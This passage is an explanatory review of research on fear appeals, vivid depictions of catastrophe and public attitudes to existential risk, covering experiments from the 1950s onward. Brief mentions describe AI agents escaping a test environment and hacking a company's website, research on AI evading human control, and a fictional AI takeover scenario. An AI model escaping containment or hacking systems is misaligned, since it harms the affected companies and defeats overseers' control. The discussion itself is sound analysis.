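# Vivid depictions of catastrophe, fear appeals and public attitudes to existential risk

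## What the question asks and how it can be tested

People who warn of nuclear war, climate collapse or a takeover by artificial intelligence (AI) often depict the disaster in films, novels, magazine articles or fictional histories of the near future. Much of this work rests on the belief that people fail to act because they cannot picture the danger, and that a good enough picture would move them. Psychologists and communication researchers have run experiments on frightening messages since the 1950s. Most of these experiments deal with personal dangers such as smoking or breast cancer, while a smaller literature deals with threats to everyone at once.

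The German philosopher Günther Anders gave an early and unusually pure version of the belief in *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957). He argued that people had become able to make things whose effects they could not imagine. A person can repent of one murder and perhaps imagine ten, but destroying a hundred thousand people "causes no difficulties whatsoever", because imagination and feeling cannot grasp killing on that scale and so do not restrain it. Anders thought that his age, which other writers called an age of fear, suffered from an inability to fear. He told readers to force themselves to feel a fear as large as the danger, and held that everyone had a duty to warn others. His argument combines a prediction about what frightened people will do with a moral demand. No experiment bears on the moral demand, because fear might be the fitting response to the bomb even if it moved nobody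 to act.

Nearly seventy years later, Noah Oppenheim, who wrote the nuclear thriller *A House of Dynamite*, gave much the same diagnosis in John Mecklin's *A conversation with Kathryn Bigelow* (2025), saying that the threat is easy to ignore "because it feels abstract". Bigelow, the film's director, hoped viewers would decide they did not want to live in such a volatile world, then contact their representatives and try to create a movement. Some AI campaigners have come to a similar view of what their cause lacks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who founded the nonprofit Palisade Research, had concluded that there was now plenty of research on how AI might evade human control and that the field needed people who could translate it for the public.

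### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, a definition that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Bostrom counts a collapse from which the survivors never recover as an existential catastrophe, but a nuclear war or a hotter climate that left people able to rebuild would not be one. Audiences may not feel this difference. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by Derek Parfit, which compares peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see a larger gap between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. He thought the gap between the wars was larger, because only the second destroys humanity's whole future. A film can show ruined cities far more easily than the loss of a billion years, so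 a viewer's horror at the ruins does not prove that they have grasped what makes the risk existential. Survey wording matters too. In a technical report, the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) calls "existential risk" jargon and notes that "extinction risk" will be clear to everyone.

A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger in order to persuade people to adopt a recommendation. Some famous warnings recommend nothing, so they don't fit this definition. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post drew more than 150 million views within days. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that Coxon named no law to pass and no project to stop. In *AI 2027*, another frightening text, Kokotajlo, Lifland,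 Larsen and colleagues (2025) narrate month by month how superhuman AI might arrive. They tried to be concrete because claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague", but they state that the scenario is not a recommendation or exhortation.

Vividness is how concrete, image-rich and emotionally engaging a depiction is, as distinct from what it argues. A depiction can be vivid without explosions. Bigelow and Oppenheim's film shows no nuclear blast, partly because Oppenheim thinks years of comic-book films have left audiences numb to images of destroyed cities. It does show an officer in the White House Situation Room finding her small son's toy dinosaur in her pocket while the missile is on its way. Depicted fear is how frightening the message's content is, as distinct from the fear the audience feels.

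A made-up leaflet helps to separate the remaining terms:

> A nuclear war would kill most people in this city within a day and leave the rest without food. The air base nine miles away makes us one of the first targets. A treaty that took missiles off high alert would make an accidental war much less likely. You can help by ringing your senator's office, which takes two minutes. If enough of us ring, the senator will vote for the treaty.

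The opening sentence is about severity, or how bad the harm would be. The mention of the air base concerns susceptibility, or how likely the harm is to reach the person addressed. The treaty concerns response efficacy, the belief that the recommended action would reduce the danger. The two-minute call concerns self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry out the action. The last sentence appeals to collective efficacy, the belief that people acting together can reduce the danger. A reader can accept any of these claims and reject the others. Someone who believes the part about the air base but thinks treaties are worthless has reason to be afraid and no reason to make the call. Vividness can also vary independently of these claims. The writer could replace "most people in this city" with the children in one named playground without changing the argument.

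Susceptibility works a little differently for extinction than for disease. In one breast cancer study, every participant learned that one woman in fourteen would develop the disease, but only the high-susceptibility version added that the reader ran that risk too. People already know that human extinction would include them, but they can still doubt whether it will happen, and whether it will happen in their lifetime.

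### Six outcomes

Advocates who report that a film or article "worked" may mean any of several things. Applied to the leaflet, a researcher could measure them like this:

| Outcome | A question or record that would measure it |
|---|---|
| Felt fear | How frightened do you feel right now? |
| Perceived probability | How likely is a nuclear war in the next ten years? |
| Salience | What are the most important problems facing the country? |
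| Policy attitude | Do you support a treaty to take missiles off high alert? |
| Intention | Do you plan to ring your senator about it? |
| Behaviour | The call log of the senator's office |

Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind and how important it seems compared with others, so the question in the table does not mention nuclear war.

A change in one of these need not bring a change in the next. Ghost films frighten people who still don't believe in ghosts afterwards, and a viewer may likewise leave a war film shaken but think war no more likely than before. Someone may put the chance of nuclear war at one in three and still spend the week worrying about rent. Greater attention can also increase support for a policy that the film-makers never wanted. *A House of Dynamite* shows interceptors failing to stop a missile, and Mecklin told its makers that some experts feared viewers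 would conclude that America needed better missile defence. Bigelow drew the opposite lesson, that no defence is infallible and the stockpile has to shrink. A viewer who now cares a great deal about nuclear weapons could reach either conclusion. A supporter of the treaty may also fail to act, because they think one phone call is pointless or because they mean to ring and forget.

With existential threats, there is a further gap between changing behaviour and reducing risk. A smoker who quits lowers her own risk that day, but a voter who phones a senator lowers nobody's risk until governments act.

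Experimenters often leave out some of these outcomes. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest pooled analysis of the field up to that time, covers 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Only 71 of the 248 studies measured felt fear, mostly to check that the message was frightening enough, so the team refers to depicted fear throughout. The team also averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviours into one score per sample, and defends this by noting that the three measures agreed closely wherever a study had all of them and that separate analyses gave consistent results. But only 17 samples had all three measures, and 170 had just one. The combined score fairly summarises persuasion in the message's direction, but it doesn't show how many people acted.

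### What an effect size means

Studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results to a common unit. The effect size d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations (the standard deviation being the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average):

d = (average of the message group − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation

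Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average d of 0.29 for fear appeals. A positive d means that people moved in the direction the message advocated, and a negative d means that the message backfired. If support for the treaty is scored from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and the comparison group averages 50, an effect of 0.29 puts the message group's average at 50 + 0.29 × 20 = 55.8.

We can also express the effect of 0.29 standard deviations as the chance that a random person who saw the message scores higher than a random person who did not. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the difference between two such people also follows a bell curve, centred on 0.29 standard deviations in favour of the message group. The spread of this difference is √2 standard deviations, because both people's scores vary. The chance that the difference is above zero is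 therefore Φ(0.29/√2) = Φ(0.205) ≈ 0.58, where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. The person who saw the message scores higher about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

A rise of 5.8 points could come from everyone moving by 5.8 points or from a fifth of the audience moving by 29 and the rest not moving, so it does not show that the message persuaded 58% of its audience. Tannenbaum and colleagues preferred comparison groups that had seen no message, but where a study had none, they used a group that had read a neutral or milder one. Strictly, then, the figure compares more depicted fear with less. Whether the rise counts as large depends on how many people it affects and how long it lasts. Politicians would notice if a leaflet moved a whole electorate by 5.8 points for a year, but the same shift in two hundred students for an hour would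 matter less.

### What each kind of study can show

In a randomized experiment, researchers randomly assign who sees the message. With enough participants, the groups start out similar in age, politics and prior worry, so a later difference between them comes from the message or from chance, and researchers can estimate how large a difference chance alone is likely to produce. Tannenbaum and colleagues included only experiments with a comparison group. An experiment's result is trustworthy, but it applies only to the message, participants and delay the researchers tested. An experiment on individuals cannot measure what happens when half a country watches the same film on one evening and argues about it at work the next day.

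Experiments are also open to demand effects, in which participants answer as the researcher seems to want. Anyone who has just read two pages on nuclear winter can guess the expected answer to "How worried are you about nuclear war?" One study in the pooled analysis measured behaviour with a leading question, "As a direct result of this message, did you seek help?" Others used medical records, which don't depend on what participants say. Researchers can also weaken demand effects by asking their questions days later, in a survey with no visible link to the message.

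In a before-and-after survey without a control group, researchers question an audience, show it the film and question it again, as several teams did around *The Day After*, the 1983 American television film about nuclear war. This design can show that answers changed, but it cannot separate the film's effect from that of other events in between, such as news coverage of the film, or from that of the first round of questions, which may have set people thinking. A shorter interval leaves fewer rival explanations but makes it easier for respondents to remember their earlier answers and guess the study's purpose.

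An opinion trend, the same poll question put to fresh samples over months or years, can show how a whole country's views moved and whether the movement lasted, but it gives little evidence of what caused it. For example, Forlini reports that before Coxon's post, anxiety about AI had already reached record levels after revelations that OpenAI's AI agents had escaped their test environment and hacked the website of the AI company Hugging Face, and that worries about data centres and jobs were also growing. If a poll in October 2026 had found more Americans afraid of AI, nobody could have worked out from it how much of the rise was due to the post.

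People who buy a ticket to a film about nuclear war, or finish a long article on climate collapse, probably worried more to begin with, so comparing them with people who didn't see or read these works can be biased by self-selection. SE Gyges makes a similar complaint in a response to *AI 2027*, saying that only a reader already heavily invested in AI safety would come away thinking it was the most important part of the story. Randomization removes this bias but introduces a smaller one. Participants in a laboratory sit through material that they might switch off at home, so an experiment can miss some defensive avoidance, which means escaping the feeling of fear by ignoring, denying or belittling the message.

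### Three expectations

Advocates and critics disagree about what vivid warnings do, and their expectations fall into three groups. The first view is that vivid depictions move people to act. Anders and Bigelow both hoped for this, and David Wallace-Wells seems to have hoped for it too. In his 2017 article on the worst cases of global warming, he told readers that "you are surely not alarmed enough". *The Power and Peril of "Climate Disaster Porn"*, published in The New Republic, reported that some climate scientists called his article unnecessarily apocalyptic. The dispute was about whether fear could help at all.

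A competing concern is that such depictions paralyse people. Forlini judged Coxon's post "more likely to create anxiety than change" because it gave the public and regulators nothing specific to act on. Several theories of fear predict a similar effect from messages that describe a threat without a remedy.

The remaining view is that the depiction fades with little effect. Gyges cites an interview in which Vice President JD Vance, asked about pausing AI development, worried that China would not pause. Gyges concludes that the scenario failed if it was meant to make such officials take a pause seriously. One interview is weak evidence, because nobody knows what Vance would have said if the scenario had never appeared. The scenario's authors also deny that they were recommending anything. Still, this view is reasonable, because most of what people watch and read has no lasting effect on their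 politics.

Each view predicts a different pattern in the data. If vivid depiction mobilises people, those who saw it should outscore the comparison group on every outcome, including behaviour, and still do so weeks later. If it paralyses them, they should be more frightened but no more willing to act, or even less willing, which would produce a negative d for intentions and behaviour. If the effect fades, any early gap should shrink towards zero. A study therefore has to measure more than fear to distinguish mobilisation from paralysis, and has to continue beyond the day of the message to distinguish mobilisation from an effect that disappears within a month. Even then, an average d of zero could mean either that the message moved nobody or that it stirred half the audience and put off the other half.

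## How picturing a disaster changes how likely and how close it seems

Viewers may leave a film about an invented missile attack thinking that a real one is more likely, even though the film is no evidence of that. The usual explanation is the availability heuristic, a shortcut in which people judge how common or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, tested the idea in experiments with 877 people. In one experiment, most participants judged that more English words begin with K than have K as their third letter. The reverse is true, but words beginning with K are easier to think of. The shortcut usually works because common things tend to come to mind easily, but it misleads people when something else, such as a recent film, has made an event easy to think of.

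### Imagining an event

Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought Carter more likely to win than did those who imagined a Ford victory. Earlier researchers had asked people to explain how an event might come about, and supposed that explaining it made it seem more likely because it supplied causes. Carroll had some students explain the victory as well as imagine it, and this made no difference to their predictions. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record, although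 the two predictions ought to move together.

Researchers have since tried the method on real dangers, with mixed results. *Risks, real and imagined* (Bulley and Schacter, 2021) discusses an experiment in which people imagined COVID-19 spreading in a scene from their own lives. This raised perceived risk more among older adults than younger ones, and older adults also looked for more information about the risk. In *Pairing facts with imagined consequences improves pandemic-related risk perception*, Sinclair, Hakimi and colleagues (2021) gave people facts about the risk together with consequences to imagine, which changed both their beliefs and intentions.

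Picturing a disaster vividly does not always make it seem riskier. In *I Can See Clearly Now*, Bø and Wolff (2020) asked 85 Norwegian students to imagine personal episodes related to climate change, such as driving onto a flooded road or bathing in a lake full of dangerous bacteria. Another 85 thought in general terms about how floods and extreme temperatures might change. The first group reported more vivid thoughts, but the two groups rated their personal risk from floods about equally, at 4.75 and 4.89 out of 7. Bø and Wolff's earlier work on terrorism also found no effect.

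This null result is weaker than it looks. The two groups differed only modestly in vividness (d = 0.35), and Bø and Wolff had chosen a sample size to detect effects of about 0.5. They also asked participants how risky it would be *if* they experienced more floods. That question is closer to severity than to probability, which is what Carroll found an effect on. An earlier experiment by Lee and colleagues did measure the perceived probability of environmental dangers. Imagining the future led people to behave in a more environmentally friendly way, apparently because the dangers seemed more likely.

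Mental images may affect judgments of risk through emotion as well as ease of recall. In *The Affective Bases of Risk Perception* (2016), 105 volunteers read about risky situations such as ignoring a persistent medical problem. Some wrote down three bad consequences of each, while the rest did sums. The researchers concluded that images raise perceived risk by causing negative feelings and stress. If so, a frightening film could make war seem more likely both because people remember it and because it upsets them.

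### Lists and stories

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, gave a more exact account of how a description can change a probability judgment. On their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has a certain support, meaning the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

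P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s stands for support. To unpack a description is to list particular ways in which it could come true. The list usually reminds people of cases they had overlooked, so it has at least as much support as the summary it replaces.

Suppose that, for one reader, "humanity dies out this century" has a support of 1 and "humanity survives the century" has a support of 19. She puts the chance of extinction at 1/(1 + 19) = 5%. A campaigner then asks her about extinction through engineered disease, nuclear war, AI or any other cause, and this list has a support of 2. Her estimate rises to 2/(2 + 19) ≈ 9.5%, although she has learned no new fact. An optimist could lower her estimate by listing ways to survive. If that raised the support for survival to 30, her original 5% would fall to 1/(1 + 30) ≈ 3%.

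In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people estimated a 58% chance that a random death had a natural cause. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%. Participants might have taken the list as a hint that the listed causes were common, so the researchers ran a version to rule this out. Each participant took the last digit of their own telephone number and estimated the percentage of couples with that many children. The average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

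The formula does not fit every case. It implies that the probabilities a person assigns to an event and its opposite always add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found sums above and below 100% in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*.

A list joins its possibilities with "or", so a longer list can correct an estimate that was too low. A story joins its events with "and", and each added event can only make the whole less probable. Take a film in which a satellite wrongly reports a missile launch, the president believes the report and orders an attack, and the enemy retaliates with everything it has. Let the chance of such a false report in the next ten years be 10%. Let the chance that the president believes it be 10%, the chance of the order after that 30%, and the chance of full retaliation 80%. The probability of the whole story is then

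0.10 × 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0024

or about a quarter of one per cent. Now the writer adds that a solar storm confused the satellite. If storms cause one in five such false reports, the probability drops to about 0.05%. Many viewers will nevertheless find the new version more convincing, because the false alarm now has a cause.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman showed that professional forecasters can commit the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two events together to be more likely than one of them. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second, although a suspension following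 an invasion cannot be more likely than a suspension for any reason.

Anyone who thinks the satellite story is as likely as its least likely step has made the same mistake. The film may also lead a viewer to raise her estimate of the chance of nuclear war by any route, which need not be a mistake, because her earlier estimate may have been too low. Sceptics can also misapply this arithmetic. The month-by-month events of *AI 2027* are very unlikely to happen as written, but that is true of any forecast that detailed, and it is little reason to think a catastrophe by some other path is unlikely.

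### When the picture will not come

All these effects depend on people managing to imagine the event. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) examined what happens when people can't. Imagining had looked powerful in earlier research. In one experiment they mention, homeowners who pictured themselves enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe.

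In one study, participants imagined catching a disease. When the symptoms were easy to picture, such as low energy and aching muscles, imagining them made the disease seem more likely. Other participants were given symptoms that are hard to picture, including an inflamed liver and a malfunctioning nervous system. Imagining the disease made it seem less likely to them, apparently because they took their difficulty as a sign that they would not catch it.

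The review *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* describes a study in which Rothman and Schwarz asked people to recall either three or eight things they did that raised their risk of heart disease. People found it easy to recall three and hard to recall eight. Among those with no family history of heart disease, people who recalled eight felt less vulnerable than people who recalled three, even though they had listed more reasons to worry.

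Human extinction is hard to picture, like the inflamed liver in Sherman's experiment and unlike the aching muscles. People can picture a burning street or a crowded hospital, but not a world with nobody left to see it. If Sherman's result applies to extinction, telling an audience to imagine the end of humanity could make it seem less likely. That is a guess, since the experiment was about catching a disease oneself. The cause of the extinction probably matters too. Most people have seen pictures of a nuclear explosion, but someone who tries to imagine AI killing everyone has to work out how it would do so, and may get stuck and conclude that it couldn't. A campaigner could avoid this by depicting an early and familiar stage, such as a power cut or an epidemic. The audience would then find that stage more likely, but might not find extinction more likely.

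### Vividness by itself

In 1982, Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence on whether a vivid message persuades better than a dull one with the same argument, and judged the effect "weak if existent at all". Experiments they published with Collins and Wood in 1988 may explain why many communicators still believe in it. People rated vivid messages as more persuasive, but those messages changed their attitudes no more than dull ones did. Advocates who choose between two films by asking which seems more persuasive may make the same mistake.

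Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 participants, most of them students. Each experiment compared a vivid version of a message with a duller one, for example a photograph with a scientific diagram, or one person's testimony with neutral information. Vividness had an average effect size of 0.31 on attitudes and 0.39 on intentions.

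Blondé and Girandola consider these results very reliable because the effects remained statistically significant whichever studies they removed. But without the outliers, the effects fell to 0.17 and 0.22. One Dutch experiment that compared statistics with a personal testimonial had an effect of 2.22 on intentions, far above any other in the set. Blondé and Girandola also excluded studies that reported a non-significant result without giving the averages, which mainly removes those that found no clear effect. An effect of about 0.2 is therefore a better guess than one of 0.3 or 0.4. It would explain why Taylor and Thompson found so little, because an experiment with fifty people in each group detects an effect of 0.2 only about one time in six.

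A vivid warning of catastrophe probably affects attitudes less than the average vivid message does. Blondé and Girandola found that vividness had a larger effect on attitudes when the topic was pleasant than when it was unpleasant. If each experiment in their list counts equally, the average effect on attitudes is about 0.66 for the eleven pleasant topics, many of them products for sale, and 0.23 for the fifteen unpleasant ones. They found no reliable difference for intentions.

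Vividness can also make a message less persuasive. In an experiment by Frey and Eagly, people who heard a concretely worded editorial agreed with it less than people who heard an abstract one (d = −0.46), perhaps because the imagery distracted them from the argument. Another explanation, proposed by Kisielius and Sternthal in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* (1984), is that vividness brings more information to mind, and the outcome depends on whether that information favours the message. A vivid account of an AI takeover would then put off a viewer who mainly associates the subject with bad science fiction.

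### Stories and closeness

Most of the messages in these experiments were short texts or advertisements, while a film or novel can hold someone's attention for hours. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), Melanie Green and Timothy Brock proposed that such works persuade through narrative transportation, a state of absorption in which attention, imagery and feelings all focus on a story's events. They had people read about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were more likely to hold beliefs that fitted the story, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom, and they noticed fewer false notes in the text. It made little difference whether the researchers presented the story as fact or fiction.

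Green and Brock propose that absorbed readers have little attention left for arguing with a story, and that its events come to feel like something they have lived through. But they mostly measured absorption rather than controlling it, so readers who already distrusted psychiatric patients may have found it easier to become absorbed in the story.

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) went further by putting each reader into the story. Participants first answered questions about their lives. An AI system used the answers to write an opening in which a misfortune happened to that person, and to plan how it might unfold. The participant then continued the story for six or seven minutes, while the system offered short continuations to accept or ignore.

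The team registered its hypotheses in advance and ran two randomized experiments with American adults, the first with 1,007 people and the second with 894. In the first experiment's scenario, the participant learned she would have to wait 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut grants for training doctors. In the second, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted her day.

Each experiment had two control groups. One read an existing story on the same general subject. In the science experiment, the story was about a girl whose cancer a new therapy had cured. In the satellite experiment, it was a NATO workshop scenario about an attack like the one in the co-written stories. These readers had also spent time thinking about the subject, and they could guess what the researchers hoped to find as easily as the co-writers could. If the co-writers score higher, guesswork and attention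 to the subject are therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

The other control group used the same AI system to write about meeting a celebrity or about sounds turning into colours, so the novelty of the system and the effort of writing cannot explain a lead over this group. The design does not separate the effect of the personal details from the effect of writing about the subject. The comparison with readers in the science experiment was also uneven, because the girl's story celebrated the achievements of science, while the co-written stories dealt with losses from budget cuts.

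The table gives the co-writers' lead over each control group in standard deviations.

| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against readers | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against readers | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Closeness, meaning how near a risk feels to one's own life, rose by almost the same amount in both experiments, but attitudes changed clearly only in the satellite experiment. Its attitude questions covered intentions as well as opinions, including whether participants would vote against a candidate who had cut the funding.

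Subtracting the rows also gives the effect of the ready-made stories compared with unrelated writing. They raised closeness by 0.44 standard deviations in the science experiment and 0.52 in the satellite one, and changed attitudes by −0.06 and 0.13. The ready-made stories, which are the kind campaigners mostly use, made the subject feel a good deal closer but hardly changed what people wanted the government to do.

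Ashkinaze and colleagues think that attitudes to science funding shifted less because people had already settled them. Science funding had received about thirty times as much news coverage as satellite security over the previous two years, and participants' ideology predicted their views on it better. In the science experiment, attitudes shifted among people who knew little about the subject and hardly at all among the rest. This explanation is plausible, but the team also changed the attitude questions between experiments, increasing their number from two to seven. One of the original two asked how much American science had benefited the participant in the past decade, and someone who had just written about waiting 14 months for a doctor may have been reluctant to give a higher answer.

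The closeness results also need some caution. In the science experiment, one question was whether participants could clearly imagine how funding cuts might affect them personally, and the co-writers had just spent six minutes imagining this. The team asked all its questions straight after the task. It also did not measure how probable the misfortune seemed, so a satellite attack may have felt closer to people without seeming more likely.

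The co-written stories seem to have worked more by connecting the subject with people's own lives than by absorbing them. In both experiments, how close the subject felt accounted for most of the statistical link between co-writing and attitudes, and absorption added little of its own. In the satellite experiment, participants noticed how much they relied on satellites for things like paying by card. But some found their story "a bit too doomsday to be believable", and some in the science experiment focused so much on their own medical predicament that they lost sight of the policy.

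The method would be hard to apply to extinction, because a participant's story about her own life has to stop when she dies. She could write about the last weeks, but they would look much like those before any other fatal disaster.

### Why extinction is hard to feel

People's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims. The psychologist Paul Slovic calls this psychic numbing, and in *"If I Look at the Mass I Will Never Act"* (2007) he describes an experiment in which participants said how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. When the disease killed 15,000 people a year, the median answer was 9,000 lives. When it killed 290,000, the median was 100,000. Participants took the size of the problem into account, and so valued a saved life at about $1,100 in the first case and $100 in the second.

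Small, Loewenstein and Slovic found in *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007) that a description of one person in need can move people more than statistics about millions. Participants who had just earned five dollars gave an average of $2.38 when shown a seven-year-old girl in Mali, $1.14 when shown statistics about millions of hungry people, and $1.43 when shown both. This suggests that a film about one family would move people more than a lecture on billions of deaths, and that mentioning those billions in the film could weaken its effect.

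Extinction kills more people than any other disaster and also rules out recovery. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested a version of Parfit's guess that most people overlook this second difference, using British and American samples with 2,507 participants in total. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. Participants ranked these from best to worst and then said which gap between neighbouring outcomes was greater. Only about 23% chose the gap between the 80% and the 100% catastrophe, as Parfit guessed. Most participants still thought humanity should prevent extinction.

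The researchers then varied the question to find out why so few people saw extinction as uniquely bad. When the victims were zebras, about 44% chose the second gap. When the catastrophe sterilised people without killing them, 47% did. In both versions participants had less human death and suffering to think about, and more of them noticed the loss of the species. A reminder to consider the long-term consequences brought the figure to around half. When the researchers added that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long and much better future, about three quarters did.

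Most people can therefore see what is special about extinction once they are prompted to think about the future that would be lost. A disaster film mostly draws attention to the deaths, which smaller catastrophes also cause. Filmmakers could show the lost future instead. But Schubert, Caviola and Faber told their participants that this future would be good, and a cinema audience might not believe that.

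## How fear is supposed to lead to action

A viewer frightened by a film can relieve her fear by doing something about the danger, or by deciding that the film was silly and thinking about something else. Since the 1950s, psychologists have proposed theories about which she will do, and have revised them when experimental results didn't match.

### The most frightening lecture

In the first study of the series, *Effects of Fear-Arousing Communications*, Janis and Feshbach (1953) divided 200 Connecticut high-school students into four groups. Three groups each heard a different version of a fifteen-minute illustrated lecture on dental hygiene. All three versions gave the same facts about decay and the same advice. The strong version dwelt on pain, disease and damage to the body, the moderate version described these dangers more factually, and the minimal version rarely mentioned them. The fourth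 group heard no dental lecture. The students answered questions about their dental habits a week before the lecture, as part of a general health survey, and again a week after it.

The most frightening lecture changed habits the least. In the minimal group, the share of students who moved towards the recommended habits was 36 percentage points larger than the share who moved away from them. The gap was 22 points in the moderate group, 8 in the strong group and zero in the group that heard no dental lecture. The strong group found its lecture more interesting than the other groups found theirs, but also disliked it more. When all the students later encountered a message that contradicted the lecture, the minimal group resisted it best.

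Janis and Feshbach suggested that the strong lecture had raised more tension than its advice could relieve, which gave the students a motive to ignore or play down the threat. This explanation became part of the drive model, which treats fear as something like thirst. *Threat, Fear, and Persuasion* (Shen and Dillard, 2014) explains that, in this model, relief from fear is a reward, so people learn whatever brings it. If proper brushing calms them, they take it up. If they are still afraid after hearing the advice, they try denial or avoidance.

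Janis later developed the idea into an inverted-U model, in which persuasion first rises and then falls as fear increases. Stern (1970), in *Anticipated Efficacy and Difficulty of Action as Determinants of Reactions to Fear*, summarises the reasoning. Mild fear signals that the danger is trivial, so people see no need to act. Moderate fear makes them do what Janis called "the work of worrying", and strong fear makes the subject too unpleasant to think about. A simple formula produces this shape. Let f be the amount of fear, from 0 to 1, and suppose that the wish to act grows in proportion to f while the share of the audience still listening shrinks to 1 − f. Then

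persuasion = f × (1 − f)

which is 0.16 when f is 0.2, rises to 0.25 when f is 0.5 and falls back to 0.16 when f is 0.8.

Persuasion in the dental experiment fell all the way from the minimal lecture to the strong one, so the results did not form an inverted U. The model fits them only if even the minimal lecture was already at or past the peak.

Other researchers soon got the opposite result. Stern lists experiments on tetanus, safe driving, smoking and even dental hygiene in which strong fear changed attitudes more than mild fear. Janis replied that the peak moves, because a good recommendation lets people tolerate more fear. If good advice halves the rate at which the audience stops listening, the formula becomes f × (1 − f/2), and persuasion increases all the way to the most frightening message possible. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the model hard to refute. Unless researchers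 say beforehand where the peak lies, they can place it high or low to fit whichever result they get.

Pooled experiments have since given the inverted U little support, but Shen and Dillard argue that those experiments tested the wrong thing. Most compare people who felt more fear with people who felt less, whereas the drive model describes one person whose fear rises and then falls. Testing the model requires measuring each person's fear before, during and after the message. Shen and Dillard reanalysed data of this kind on a flu vaccination message and found that the curve of people's fear over time predicted how far the message persuaded them. If they are right, a film that ends with the missile still in the air may persuade less than one that gives the audience some relief, even if both are equally frightening at their worst moment. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from one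 reanalysis of responses to a single vaccination message.

### A map to the health centre

A second difficulty for the drive model was that fear could change what people thought without changing what they did. Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965), in *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior*, gave Yale students messages about tetanus that urged them to get vaccinated and varied in how frightening they were. Some students also received a specific plan, which listed the times when shots were available, marked the health centre on a campus map, and asked them to look through their weekly schedule and choose a time to go.

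The more frightening message improved attitudes to vaccination and strengthened intentions to get the shot, but it had no effect on whether students got it. Of the students with a plan, 28% got the shot, compared with 3% of those whom the researchers had only encouraged. Final-year students presumably knew roughly where their health centre was, so the map probably mattered mainly as part of deciding when to go. Students also needed some fear to act, so a plan alone was not enough.

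These percentages come from groups of only about thirty students, so the comparison is between roughly eight vaccinations and one. The finding about fear is also less settled than the one about plans. Stern cites two other tetanus experiments, both from 1966, in which the stronger message increased vaccination.

Leventhal's answer was the parallel process model of 1970, which separates danger control from fear control, two processes that the drive model had combined. Danger control is solving the problem, as when a student thinks about tetanus, considers what would prevent it and arranges to get a shot. Fear control is the effort to feel better, for instance by changing the subject or, in Leventhal's phrase, trying to "dull awareness of external danger". Both start from the same message and can happen at the same time, though each can interfere with the other. Where the drive model holds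 that people act to relieve their fear, Leventhal's holds that they act because they have understood a danger and found a way to deal with it, and that their fear may only hinder them.

Leventhal's model explains the tetanus results better than the drive model does. A plan helps with danger control, so it can increase vaccination without making anyone more or less afraid. But Leventhal did not specify when danger control would dominate and when fear control would, so the model might not help someone designing a leaflet decide what to write.

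### Threat and coping

In *A Protection Motivation Theory of Fear Appeals and Attitude Change* (1975), Ronald Rogers proposed that three parts of a message matter: how bad the event would be, how probable it is, and how well the recommended response protects against it. People's judgments of these three things together produce protection motivation, the wish to protect oneself. In this first version of the theory, the judgments multiply, so someone who thinks the response is useless has no motivation to adopt it, however bad or probable she thinks the event is.

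A smoker may be sure that quitting prevents cancer but also that she cannot quit. To account for this, Maddux and Rogers (1983), in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, added self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry out the recommended action, to the theory. They had 153 student smokers read made-up essays that varied in the stated likelihood and severity of smoking's harms, the effectiveness of quitting in reducing them, and the reader's ability to control her smoking. Smokers who read that they could control their smoking formed stronger intentions to do so.

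Rogers's revised theory groups these judgments into two appraisals:

threat appraisal = severity + susceptibility − rewards of the risky behaviour

coping appraisal = response efficacy + self-efficacy − costs of the response

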